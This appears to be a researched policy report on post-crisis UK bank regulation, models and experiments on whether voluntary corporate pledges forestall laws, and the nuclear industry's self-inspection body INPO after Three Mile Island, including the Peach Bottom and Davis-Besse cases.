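But the staff had new legal objectives and different bosses. A scandal over mis-sold insurance could no longer take up the time of the people supervising a bank's capital, as it could when one team did both jobs. The FPC was a new body with powers that none of the three authorities had held.

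The FSA might have achieved some of this without being abolished. In 2009 its board agreed that, if the FSA survived, it should have separate sub-boards for soundness and conduct. The board decided to wait for the election, and the new government then chose to break up the FSA. Several other improvements did not depend on the breakup.

| Change | Origin | Did it require breaking up the FSA? |
|---|---|---|
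| More supervisors for large banks | The FSA's own reforms, from 2008 | No |
| Legal powers to handle a failing bank | Banking Act 2009 | No |
| Higher capital and cash requirements | Basel III, an international agreement of 2010 | No |
| Separation of everyday banking from investment banking | Banking reform act of 2013 | No |
| Personal accountability for senior managers | Banking reform act of 2013 | No |
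| A committee for risks to the whole system | Financial Services Act 2012 | No, though the same act did both |
| Separate regulators for soundness and conduct | Financial Services Act 2012 | Yes |

The FSA increased its RBS team from 4.5 people in October 2007 to 23 in June 2011, almost two years before the new regulators opened. Capital rules probably mattered even more. The FSA estimated that RBS's best-quality capital at the end of 2007 would have been about 2 percent of its risk-weighted assets under the Basel III definitions. The new standard for a bank of its size was 9.5 percent in normal times. RBS could not have launched its bid for ABN AMRO under those rules, whichever agency supervised it.

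### The two banking commissions

In June 2010, on the day it announced the new regulators, the government appointed a commission under the economist Sir John Vickers to recommend reforms to the structure of banking. The commission had no influence on the decision to break up the FSA, which the government had already made.

The Independent Commission on Banking's *Final Report* (2011) addressed the problem that governments had rescued banks because letting them fail would have cut off payments, deposits and loans. It proposed a "ring-fence" that would require large banks to put ordinary customers' deposits and overdrafts into a separate subsidiary with its own capital and a mostly independent board. Trading in derivatives and most dealings with other financial firms would stay outside the subsidiary. If the investment bank failed, the authorities could keep the subsidiary running without rescuing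 the whole group.

The commission considered completely separating the two kinds of banking but thought a ring-fence would bring most of the benefits at a lower cost. It also wanted large retail banks to have equity of at least 10 percent of risk-weighted assets, compared with the basic Basel minimum of 7 percent. In December 2011 the government agreed to implement most of the recommendations, according to Shearman & Sterling's *The Vickers Report and the UK Government's Response* (2012).

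A second commission followed the revelation in 2012 that banks had manipulated Libor, an interest rate used in contracts around the world. Parliament set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, with ten members from both houses, led by Andrew Tyrie, a Conservative MP. Its report, *Changing banking for good* (2013), described an "accountability firewall" that protected senior bankers. Because decisions were collective, regulators could seldom prove that any one person was at fault. The FSA had this problem at RBS, where its lawyers found many poor decisions but no case against the top executives that was likely to succeed.

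The commission proposed assigning every important responsibility in a bank to a named person in advance. The government accepted its main recommendations within three weeks, according to *Changing Banking for Good or for Better?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2013). Parliament enacted the main proposals of both commissions in December 2013.

| Proposal | What happened |
|---|---|
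| Ring-fence for everyday banking | In force since January 2019 |
| Named managers responsible for each area | In force for banks since March 2016 |
| Managers must prove they took reasonable steps when a bank breaks the rules | Enacted in 2013, but Parliament reversed it before it took effect |
| A crime of reckless misconduct by senior bankers | Enacted, but only for decisions that cause a bank to fail |
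| Regulators, not politicians, control the limit on bank borrowing | The FPC received the power in 2015 |

Tyrie's commission reported while a banking bill to create the ring-fence was before Parliament, so the government could add the new rules on managers to it. The commissioners also sat in Parliament and could press for amendments themselves. The American inquiry into the same crisis, by contrast, reported after Congress had legislated. But the commission's influence had limits. Two years after the act passed, the Treasury decided that the burden-of-proof rule was unfair to managers, and the commission no longer existed to defend it.

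### The record since 2013

Since 2014 the Bank of England has regularly tested whether the largest lenders could survive a severe recession, and has published the results for each bank. The Co-operative Bank fell short in 2014 and RBS in 2016, and both had to strengthen their plans for raising capital. All seven banks tested in 2025 passed. The FSA had used stress tests during the crisis, but regular public tests began under the new structure, after the FPC recommended them in 2013.

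These results depend on the Bank's assumptions about what a crisis would look like. The pandemic tested the major banks in practice, and they kept lending, but the government also gave their borrowers enormous support. The FPC had less success outside banking. In 2018 it examined the risks from pension funds' borrowing, yet in 2022 the Bank had to buy £19.3 billion of government bonds to stop those funds from being forced into a destructive sell-off.

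The collapse of America's Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 was a small test of how the British authorities handle a failing bank. The Bank of England first planned to put the bank's British subsidiary into insolvency, but over a weekend it sold the subsidiary to HSBC for £1 instead. Customers kept access to about £6.7 billion in deposits, and taxpayers paid nothing.

This went far better than Northern Rock, and having the supervisor inside the Bank probably helped. But the legal power to force the sale came from the Banking Act 2009, which predates the breakup of the FSA. The UK Parliament's *Financial Services Bill Explanatory Notes* (2010) describe the Act as creating a permanent regime for failing banks. The government also had to exempt HSBC from parts of the ring-fence to make the sale work. It is also much easier to find a buyer for a bank this small than for one the size of RBS.

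The FCA failed in its core job of protecting consumers when London Capital & Finance sold high-risk bonds to the public. The company collapsed in January 2019, owing about £237 million to some 11,600 people. A financial adviser had warned the FCA about it in 2015. The Treasury used a power in the 2012 act to require an independent investigation, which Dame Elizabeth Gloster, a former judge, completed in 2020. She found that the FCA had not supervised the company effectively, because its staff had concentrated on the narrow set of activities the FCA regulated instead of looking at the whole business, and had mishandled repeated warnings.

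This is hard to blame on a conflict between soundness and conduct, because the FCA no longer supervised the large banks' capital. Its staff made a mistake much like the FSA's at RBS by checking whether the firm met particular requirements without asking how it made its money.

### Supervision or structure

The FSA's own review of RBS supports the view that the agency's approach to supervision mattered more than the structure of regulation. The FSA's managers chose to rely on banks' assurances and gave supervisors too few staff to do anything else. They reversed both choices before the government broke up the agency. A separate prudential regulator in 2006 would have faced the same political pressure as the FSA and probably shared its confidence in financial markets.

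The review also contains evidence for splitting up the Authority, whose staff neglected banks' capital and cash partly because they were busy with the treatment of customers. A specialist regulator is less likely to make that mistake when banks seem safe. This benefit is hard to measure because it should matter most in years when nothing goes wrong.

Experience in other countries offers little support for any one structure. Australia's large banks came through 2008 well under twin peaks, but the country also had a strong economy, and its prudential regulator had failed to prevent the collapse of HIH, a major insurer, in 2001. The Netherlands also had twin peaks and had to rescue several of its largest financial companies in 2008. Canada avoided bank failures with a prudential supervisor outside its central bank. Ireland's single regulator was legally part of the central bank, and its deferential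 supervision preceded one of the world's most expensive banking collapses. The Bank of England was supervising Britain's banks when BCCI failed in 1991 and Barings in 1995.

A handful of countries with different economies and mortgage markets can't settle the question, but their experience makes it unlikely that regulatory structure alone decides whether banks fail. The Independent Commission on Banking expected the PRA to improve supervision, but argued that supervisors would never know enough to prevent every failure. It concluded that banks needed enough capital, and a simple enough structure, to limit the damage when supervisors made mistakes.

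The Treasury is more confident, judging in its 2021 assessment that the new structure achieved its aim of a clearer focus on soundness and conduct. But the Treasury was assessing its own policy, and the main evidence it cites is the regulators' active program of reform, much of which carried out Basel III and the 2013 act.

### Growth and further mergers

Before the crisis, the FSA had to take account of the international competitiveness of British finance. Parliament dropped that duty in 2012, then brought back a stronger version in 2023. The PRA and FCA now have a secondary objective to support growth and competitiveness, but only so far as this is compatible with their main objectives. The new objective is more limited than the political demands of 2005, but it gives ministers and banks a legal basis for complaining that a rule is too strict.

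Regulators have since relaxed several requirements. In January 2025 the PRA postponed the last part of the Basel rules until January 2027, citing uncertainty about what the United States would do. The next month the government raised the threshold for mandatory ring-fencing from £25 billion to £35 billion of core deposits. In December 2025 the FPC lowered its benchmark for capital across the banking system from 14 to 13 percent of risk-weighted assets. The FPC argued that banks had become less risky, so the new objective was not the only reason for these changes. Capital requirements are still far above those of 2007.

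In August 2026 the Treasury announced plans to give the Bank of England a secondary objective to encourage innovation in payments, according to Gayed (2026), in *UK Payments Objective Borrows a Template That's Untested*. A new Financial Services and Markets Bill reached the House of Commons in September and was still there in late November, according to the UK Parliament's page for the *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026). Supporters think the bill could make the FCA faster, as Salem and Borley (2026) argue in *The parliamentary bill that could speed up the FCA*. Some members of the House of Lords objected that it removed their chamber's oversight of the regulators (Norman (2026), in *Peers round on Labour for ‘eliminating’ financial watchdog oversight*).

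In March 2025 the government also announced plans to merge the Payment Systems Regulator, which oversees the networks behind card payments and bank transfers, into the FCA. The 2013 act created the regulator, so ministers can't abolish it by order, whereas the American interior secretary abolished the offshore drilling bureaus that way. In November 2026 the regulator still had all its powers while the government waited for legislation, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Leave MoU Unchanged as Planned PSR Consolidation Awaits Primary Legislation* (2026).

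## When voluntary action heads off a law: models and experiments

Companies that face a possible law can sometimes avoid it by voluntarily making part of the improvement it would require. Economists have worked out when this benefits the companies and whether the public gains or loses. Experiments on one step of the argument, that voluntary action lowers support for regulation, have produced conflicting results.

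### Offering just enough

Organizing and lobbying for a law are expensive for the people who would benefit from it, and they may still lose. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) base their model in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* on this. Companies first choose how much to improve voluntarily, and the public then decides whether a campaign for a law is still worth its cost.

The model resembles older ones in which a company keeps a rival out of its market, usually by making entry less profitable. Here, companies keep the public out of politics by making people better off, which leaves them with less to gain from a law.

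Suppose a law is worth 60 to the public and would cost companies 100. If the public spends 20 on a campaign, the law has a 50 percent chance of passing, and no chance otherwise. Campaigning therefore gives the public an expected net gain of 10 (half of 60, minus 20) and companies an expected loss of 50.

Now the companies make a pledge that is worth 25 to the public and costs them 15. A law would then add only 35 for the public. Half of that is 17.5, which is less than the cost of the campaign, so the public doesn't campaign. The companies save 35 in expectation, and the public gets 25 instead of 10.

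The companies could have offered slightly less. If a law is worth B, and a campaign for it costs C and succeeds with probability p, a pledge worth v stops the campaign when p × (B − v) is no more than C. The smallest pledge that works is B − C/p, which is 20 in this example. The table shows how this minimum changes with p.

| Chance that a campaign succeeds | Public's net gain from campaigning | Smallest pledge that stops the campaign |
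|---|---|---|
| 30% | −2 | None needed |
| 50% | 10 | 20 |
| 80% | 28 | 35 |
| 100% | 40 | 40 |

An honest pledge that is large enough to stop a worthwhile campaign always leaves the public at least as well off as campaigning would. But the public would do better if the legislature passed the law without a campaign. The numbers used here also make the pledge look better than it otherwise would, because this law costs companies more than it gives the public.

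Maxwell and his co-authors also studied releases of toxic chemicals in the United States, using growth in conservation group membership as a measure of the threat of regulation. They found that companies cut their releases more when the threat grew. This supports the first half of the model, that companies respond to political pressure. It is weaker evidence for the second half, that their response heads off a law, because a fall in pollution doesn't show that anyone gave up on one. Companies may also have been responding to customers or employees who cared more about the environment.

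### When the pledge is false

The public in this example knows what the pledge is worth. Suppose the pledge delivers only 5 but the public believes it delivers 25. The public still doesn't campaign, so it gets 5, when it could have expected 10 if the companies had promised nothing. If it knew the truth, it would campaign and could expect 12.5: the 5 from the pledge, plus half of the other 55, minus the 20 it spends.

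Companies have a reason to cheat, because delivering 5 costs them 3 instead of 15 if their costs shrink in proportion. An outside check can remove that incentive if it exposes a false pledge while a campaign could still succeed. The campaign would then go ahead, and the companies' expected cost would rise to 51.5. On these numbers, cheating has a higher expected cost than honesty once the chance of exposure is above about 25 percent. The check can therefore miss most false pledges and still keep companies honest, but an audit published after the public has lost interest would deter much less cheating.

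Exposure may also affect the public less than this calculation implies. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, surveyed 2,112 Swiss citizens about either plastic packaging or emissions from imported cars. One group read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. A second read about what companies were doing voluntarily, and a third read the same account followed by an accusation of greenwashing, or exaggerating or faking environmental efforts.

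The accusation made people think self-regulation was less effective and environmental protection less compatible with companies' profits, but it only modestly changed their views on whether the government should step in. People on the political right, whose earlier views the accusation contradicted most, were more likely to increase their support for a law. Kolcava concludes that petitions and organized campaigns check companies better than broad shifts in opinion do, which suggests that an auditor's finding needs an organization ready to use it.

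### The threat of law

In the first model, the companies alone decide what to offer. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models a voluntary agreement between a regulator and a polluter, who takes part because refusing might lead to legislation.

The threat of a law limits how much companies will agree to spend. With a 50 percent chance of a law costing 100, they should prefer any agreement that costs them less than 50. If the chance falls to 10 percent, they should refuse to pay more than 10, and even the modest pledge in the example, at 15, becomes too expensive. The regulator should refuse an agreement that gives the public less than it could expect from pursuing a law. Between those limits, the result depends on who bargains better. A minister who publicly rules out legislation before the talks begin gives up most of the government's bargaining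 power.

The same reasoning suggests that companies will make their strongest offers soon after a disaster, when a law looks most likely, and will be tempted to do less later. The simple model leaves out this temptation because it treats a pledge as permanent. If companies can drop a pledge once public attention fades, the public has to pay for a second campaign. That campaign might have a 30 percent chance of success, and at those odds campaigning is no longer worth the money.

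*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models the contest between government and companies over time, and includes activists who can organize boycotts. It finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. Waiting gives companies a chance to solve the problem more cheaply than legislation would, but it leaves people exposed to the danger in the meantime.

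Real industries also contain many companies, and each would like the others to pay to head off the law. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, study an industry that must meet a joint target for cutting emissions or face a tax. They find that some companies will take part even though others benefit for free.

For example, using the earlier numbers, suppose five equal companies face the law, each with an expected loss of 10, and the pledge costs 15 in total. No company would pay 15 alone. Two would pay 7.5 each, and neither could quit without bringing the threat back. A third has no reason to join, because the other two will pay anyway. A voluntary program can therefore work with low participation, but the whole industry's protection from a law then depends on a few members.

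*Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2011) finds that when a company improves before the government acts, society is better off if the government can only impose a mandatory rule, but worse off if the government chooses to negotiate a voluntary agreement instead.

*Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon 2000) looks at programs in which a government offers companies publicity and some technical help for meeting environmental goals. Governments may use these weak programs because political opposition has already made a tax impossible. In that case the failure of the tax led to the program, but someone who saw a voluntary program and no law could easily conclude that the program had headed off the law.

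### Whether a pledge lowers support for regulation

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz ran experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials. They told participants about voluntary environmental programs and measured how much regulation they still wanted. Relatively modest programs made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

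This fits the model well, but a later attempt to reproduce part of it mostly failed. *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023) reports two preregistered experiments that used real corporate campaigns, with more than 2,800 participants chosen to resemble the American population.

The first experiment tested whether learning about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste changed support for laws that require a refundable deposit on bottles. The effect was not statistically significant. Learning about the pledges improved people's opinion of the company's morality and credibility, but didn't make them more likely to follow its advice to support or oppose a law.

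The researchers' second experiment was about neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees, because opinions on them were probably less fixed. Malhotra and his co-authors had found their largest effect on this issue. Participants read that Walmart was trying to limit the chemicals and that the environmental group Friends of the Earth had endorsed its efforts. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100 based on a comparison of different groups of people, and by about 5 based on the same people's answers before and after. The endorsement may explain some of that rise, because Friends of the Earth campaigns on the issue.

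Two effects seemed to work against each other. People who read about Walmart thought the company was less likely to oppose regulation, and this belief was associated with more support for a law. They also thought the problem was already being fixed, which was associated with less support. Kim and colleagues argue that such opposing effects usually leave only a small overall change.

They also repeated the earlier experiment in which every company takes part, because a single company's pledge is not a fair test of a claim about whole industries. They found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support fell by less than two points, and that result was only marginally significant. The replication asked the same people twice, and some may have stuck to their first answer to be consistent. But in the Walmart study, asking twice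 had picked up a larger effect than the other method, so it can't have hidden every change of mind.

| Voluntary action | Law in question | Change in public support |
|---|---|---|
| Coca-Cola's plastic pledges | Bottle deposits | No significant change |
| Walmart's limits on insecticides | Two bans and a labeling rule | Up 3 to 5 points |
| Action by the whole industry | Insecticide rules | No effect, or down by less than 2 points |

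Other studies are also mixed. Kim and her co-authors describe a study in which individual companies' commitments moderately increased support for regulation, particularly among conservatives. A 2021 Swiss paper by Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (listed among the results in NRP 73's *Voluntary corporate environmental initiatives*) reported that voluntary initiatives can reduce public pressure to regulate what companies do abroad.

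*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a survey experiment from July 2026, has people choose between hypothetical sets of AI rules, some developed by governments and others by technology firms. This can measure whom people would rather have writing the rules, but not whether they lose interest in a law once companies have made a pledge.

On balance, there is little evidence that an ordinary corporate pledge turns the public against regulation. The evidence is stronger for joint pledges by a whole industry, such as those American railroads made after the 2023 derailment at East Palestine, Ohio, and those leading AI companies have made since that year. But the best replication found that even joint pledges had almost no effect on the general public.

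The model may still hold despite this result, because most voters never campaign for anything. Activists decide whether to spend the 20, and they have to persuade officials and legislators. Malhotra and his colleagues found an effect in both groups, neither of which the replication tested. Kim and her colleagues acknowledge that pledges might still help companies lobby regulators, or lead activists to press companies for changes instead of pressing for laws.

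### When companies keep their promises

The effect of a pledge also depends on whether the companies that make it follow through. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) followed American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Plants were more likely to act on a commitment to regulate themselves when inspectors watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of penalties or had a poor compliance record.

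The models and the finding about threats deal with different threats, so they may conflict less than they seem to. In the models, companies act because a new law could affect their whole industry. The finding concerns penalties against a single plant that is probably in trouble already. A manager who signs up to escape a fine may have no interest in the program once the danger has passed. Short and Toffel's explanation is that heavy-handed threats undermine a company's own sense that it ought to comply. Their data come from plants that chose whether to make a commitment, so some of the difference may reflect the kind of plant that signed up under threat.

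A companion study, Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that plants that committed to policing themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. Regulators also inspected or otherwise scrutinized them less. The study found strong evidence of both effects at plants with clean records, but no evidence of either at plants with worse records.

This seriously limits voluntary programs set up after disasters, because the companies most likely to cause the next one are probably the least likely to keep their promises. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement. It seems to work best where inspectors are already doing their job, which is rarely the case when a government turns to pledges because it has no law.

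### How a pledge can help a law pass

A pledge may raise the chance of passing a law, which the example so far has assumed is unchanged. Companies that have already paid for an improvement have less to lose from a rule requiring it, and legislators can see that the improvement is possible. With the pledge worth 25 in place, a campaign for the remaining 35 becomes worthwhile again if its chance of success rises from 50 percent to above 57 percent.

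Free-riding gives some companies another reason to want a law. The two companies that pay 7.5 each for the pledge would pay only 3 each if a law made all five share the cost. They would still oppose the original law, which would cost them 20 each, so they are likely to support a bill only if it requires no more than they already do.

A voluntary program can also supply the text of a later rule, as the oil industry's safety standard did for offshore drilling in 2010. If a program published audited data, legislators would have better evidence of what a rule would cost and which companies were falling short, but companies trying to head off a law have little reason to collect such data.

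## The nuclear industry's own inspectorate after Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. By the end of the year, the companies that owned American nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of experts to inspect every member's plants. Few voluntary programs check their members as closely. INPO later became a model for an offshore drilling body and for proposals that AI companies create a similar organization.

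### Why the utilities acted

President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission to investigate the accident. John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, chaired the twelve-member commission (Nuclear News, 2022). The Kemeny Commission reported in October 1979. It wanted a new federal agency to prescribe strict standards, and it wanted the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". It also called for accredited training institutions for plant operators, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*.

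The utilities had already started work by then. INPO's founders described its origins at a public meeting in March 1980, recorded in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980). William Lee, INPO's chairman, said that many in the industry had seen the need for it in April and May of 1979. The Kemeny Commission therefore gave the idea public backing but did not originate it. Lee admitted that companies had equated obeying the regulations with being safe. He also said they now understood their "interdependence", because all of them could lose the right to operate after an accident at one plant.

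The nuclear industry had good reason to worry. Wallace (2011), in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, reports that 100 planned plants were cancelled after the accident and no new license was issued for 32 years. High interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand also contributed to the cancellations.

INPO began with a budget of $11 million for 1980. Its first president was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral who had been the first captain of the *Nautilus*, the first nuclear submarine. By 2010 INPO had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million, which the utilities paid in proportion to the number of reactors they owned.

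### How the institute inspects and rates plants

*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the Oil Spill Commission's 2011 report on the Deepwater Horizon disaster, gives the fullest public description of inspections by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). At the time, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were experts from other companies who joined for a single inspection.

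The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site and another week or two writing and reviewing its report. It watched operators handle simulated emergencies and looked at maintenance, engineering and training. INPO avoided checklists so that managers would not aim only to complete them. After the evaluation, the plant had to document what it would do about each problem the team found.

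INPO also gave every site a grade from 1 (the best) to 5. About 40 percent got a 1, 40 to 50 percent a 2, and 10 to 15 percent a 3 or 4. Once a year, INPO's president met the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain the grade immediately. At a larger dinner afterward, INPO named only the plants that had received a 1.

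Good grades also lower a site's insurance premiums. The utilities jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to plants and the cost of interruptions. A utility that leaves INPO must tell the insurer promptly and show how it will get equivalent oversight, and none had ever done so. Membership is legally voluntary, but a company that quit could lose its coverage.

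In 1985 INPO set up the National Academy for Nuclear Training, which reviews and accredits utilities' training for all key jobs. Plants must renew their accreditation every four years, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *40 Years After Three Mile Island, Nuclear Plants Are Among the Safest*.

### Peach Bottom

The best-documented case of pressure on a failing member is Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. In January 1988 Zack Pate, then INPO's president, sent the company's board a twelve-page history of the plant's problems. Austin, the company's president, forwarded it to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors (Austin 1988).

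In December 1984 INPO found that performance at Peach Bottom was declining and told the company's top executives. A year later it gave the plant a grade of 5. Pate found the executives so defensive that he wrote to the chief executive again and later visited him in Philadelphia. In October 1986 INPO raised the grade to 4.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was also dissatisfied. Its records show that it fined the company $200,000 in June 1986 for a series of operator errors. In November the NRC's chairman met the company's chief executive privately to express concern.

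Neither body discovered the worst problem. Late in 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric to make its control room staff more professional. The engineers saw operators sleeping on duty, and told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) after failing to get the company's managers to act. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) dates the report to March 24, 1987. A week later the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. In later company interviews, people alleged that there had been video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and that on one occasion everyone there was asleep.

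INPO had more influence once Peach Bottom was closed. It assembled a panel of five industry experts to advise on the recovery. In August Pate told a committee of the board that the company's recovery plan did not address the underlying problem, its senior management. In September INPO gave the plant another rating of 5. In a letter in January, Pate called the operators' behavior "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and blamed executives for letting it develop. He also asked the company to show the letter to its insurer, the plant's other owners and the NRC.

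Austin resigned on February 3, 1988, according to Three Mile Island Alert, a local watchdog group. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988) reports that the chief executive announced his retirement in March. The NRC voted to allow a restart in April 1989. By then the shutdown had cost the company about $250 million, including its share of a record $1.25 million fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

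In Pate's chronology, INPO diagnosed Peach Bottom's troubles more than two years before the shutdown, but its warnings changed little while the reactors were running. That doesn't support the Oil Spill Commission's account, which presents the case as proof of INPO's power and says INPO's concerns prompted the NRC's order. The plant was also still running more than a year after it first received a grade of 5, which the Commission says triggers a shutdown. The NRC's fine had not worked either. The company replaced its leaders only after a federal order had stopped the plant from earning money and INPO had told the board whom to blame.

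World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in its first 15 years, persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay starting them until they had fixed specific safety problems.

### What improved

American plants became much more reliable after 1980. The figures below come from two Nuclear Energy Institute reports, *U.S. Nuclear Power Plant Performance* (1998) and *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020). The institute is the industry's lobby group, but much of its data comes from INPO and the NRC.

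| Measure | 1980 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned automatic shutdowns in a year, median plant | 7.3 | 0 (2000) |
| Capacity factor (output as a share of the maximum possible) | 54% | 70.3% (1997), 93.4% (2018) |
| Workers' total radiation dose per boiling water reactor | 859 man-rem | 184 man-rem (1997) |
| Workers' total radiation dose per pressurized water reactor | 417 man-rem | 124 man-rem (1997) |

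A median of zero shutdowns means only that at least half of plants had none. The national total has fallen less, by a factor of about six since the late 1980s.

INPO reported no significant operational events in 2018, though earlier progress was uneven. Performance improved in the mid-1980s, but in 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that six of its seven indicators, including significant events, had leveled off or worsened slightly. Only automatic shutdowns were still falling.

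These indicators are related to the risk of a major accident but don't measure it directly. An unplanned shutdown stresses equipment and depends on safety systems, so fewer of them should make a plant safer. A high capacity factor, however, could mean that managers are putting off repairs. The industry's 2020 report uses NRC risk models to estimate that better equipment and fewer disruptions cut risk at a range of typical plants by a factor of three to seven. This estimate addresses accident risk more directly, but the models can include only the kinds of failure their builders thought of.

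### Other explanations

Every utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so members can't be compared with non-members. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modeled INPO's effects in 1998 and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Such a model can show that INPO plausibly caused these improvements, but it can't rule out other causes.

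The strongest rival explanation is federal regulation. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits the new rules and tougher enforcement with the gains in safety. It argues that Congress began to weaken oversight in the 1990s. The indicators kept improving after that, which suggests that regulation wasn't the whole explanation, but the improvement may have come from habits and equipment that the earlier rules had forced on companies.

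The NRC clearly deserves some of the credit for workers' low radiation doses. For decades its rules have required companies to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even below the legal limits. In July 2026 the NRC proposed dropping this requirement, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear regulators remove requirement to keep radiation 'as low as is reasonably* (2026). If the requirement is dropped and doses stay low, that will be some evidence that the industry's own standards are enough.

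Companies would also have learned from experience without an institute. The number of operating plants rose from 68 in 1980 to 105 in 1998, and owners eventually closed some of the worst performers, which would raise average performance even if no other plant improved. But INPO was one of the main ways companies learned from each other. It collected reports of mishaps, removed the plant's name and sent out the lessons. This worked only if members paid attention. In April 1986 Pate complained to Philadelphia Electric that operators at Peach Bottom had mishandled control rods and had not been trained on similar errors at other plants.

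Market restructuring is a third possible explanation. From the late 1990s, many states stopped guaranteeing utilities their costs plus a fair return. Owners who sold power at market prices could keep the profit from running a reactor for more of the year, and larger companies bought plants. This may explain much of the later rise in capacity factor, which rose from 70.3 percent in 1997 to 88 percent by 2003, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*. Average refueling shutdowns have also shortened by about two-thirds since the 1990s. But restructuring came too late to explain the fall in unplanned shutdowns and workers' radiation doses, most of which had happened by 1997.

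INPO probably made a real contribution, especially in the 1980s and early 1990s, but nobody can say how much of the improvement would have happened without it.

### Rees's conditions for effective self-regulation

The best-known explanation of why INPO worked is in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees. The title refers to his first condition, that a serious accident at any plant would threaten every operator. A well-run utility therefore had a selfish reason to care about a badly run utility hundreds of miles away.

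The second condition is that the members are few and don't compete closely. In 1979 most utilities had a monopoly in their own area, so telling other companies about a fault didn't lose them any customers. The chief executives could all fit in one room, and they met every year. Even so, officials told Rees that before the accident each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself".

Finally, if a company ignores INPO, the institute can tell the NRC, which licenses nuclear plants and can close them. The Peach Bottom case suggests that the NRC's backing matters a great deal.

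Before Fukushima, Japan, like the United States, had a small group of regional power companies whose reputations depended on one another. But Japan's regulator was weak, and the companies worked together to delay stricter rules. They had not yet had a meltdown of their own, though, so they may not have believed in the danger as the Americans did after 1979.

The other comparison is with coal ash. The Oil Spill Commission recounts that American electric utilities opposed regulation of this toxic waste and offered a voluntary plan, and that the Environmental Protection Agency backed away from regulating it. In 2008 a Tennessee Valley Authority dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The Authority was also a member of INPO, so the same utility could belong to a strict program for nuclear safety and a weak one for coal ash.

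The second condition may be less important than Rees thought. Restructuring made some utilities compete to sell electricity, but they all stayed in INPO. New companies will test his account further. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal program for new reactor designs had joined INPO's program for suppliers, though another hoped to. An adviser to one start-up, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small reactors. The many start-ups compete for the same investors and customers, but an accident at one would also hurt the older utilities. Insurers may eventually give the start-ups a reason to join.

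### Secrecy and the corrosion at Davis-Besse

INPO shows a plant's grade to the utility's managers, the other chief executives and the industry's insurer, but it does not publish the results. In 1986 people who lived near Peach Bottom had no way of knowing that the plant had the lowest possible grade. INPO's defenders reply that managers and workers speak more openly when their words won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. INPO also meets the NRC four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants. This partly answers the objection to secrecy, because the regulator can act on what it hears. But outside researchers still can't check whether INPO's grades predict which plants will have trouble.

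The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has criticized both INPO and the NRC for inspecting some plants without enough rigor. It has also questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it. INPO's chief executive told the Oil Spill Commission in 2010 that the institute is legally barred from lobbying for nuclear power. INPO's treatment of Philadelphia Electric shows it was willing to attack the leaders of a member company, at least after a scandal.

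In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold in the high-pressure cooling water. The damage had built up over several years, while INPO was regularly evaluating the plant.

The NRC also missed the corrosion, which is the usual defense of INPO. In late 2001 the NRC let the owner, which had given it false information about earlier inspections, postpone an inspection of the lid by several weeks. The NRC's failure makes INPO look no worse than the government, but it weakens the argument that two sets of inspectors are safer than one. If both rely on what the company tells them, as Japan's regulator did at Hamaoka, both can make the same mistake. The performance figures did not reveal the problem either, because a reactor can keep generating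 electricity until a corroding lid fails.

### A complement that may become a substitute

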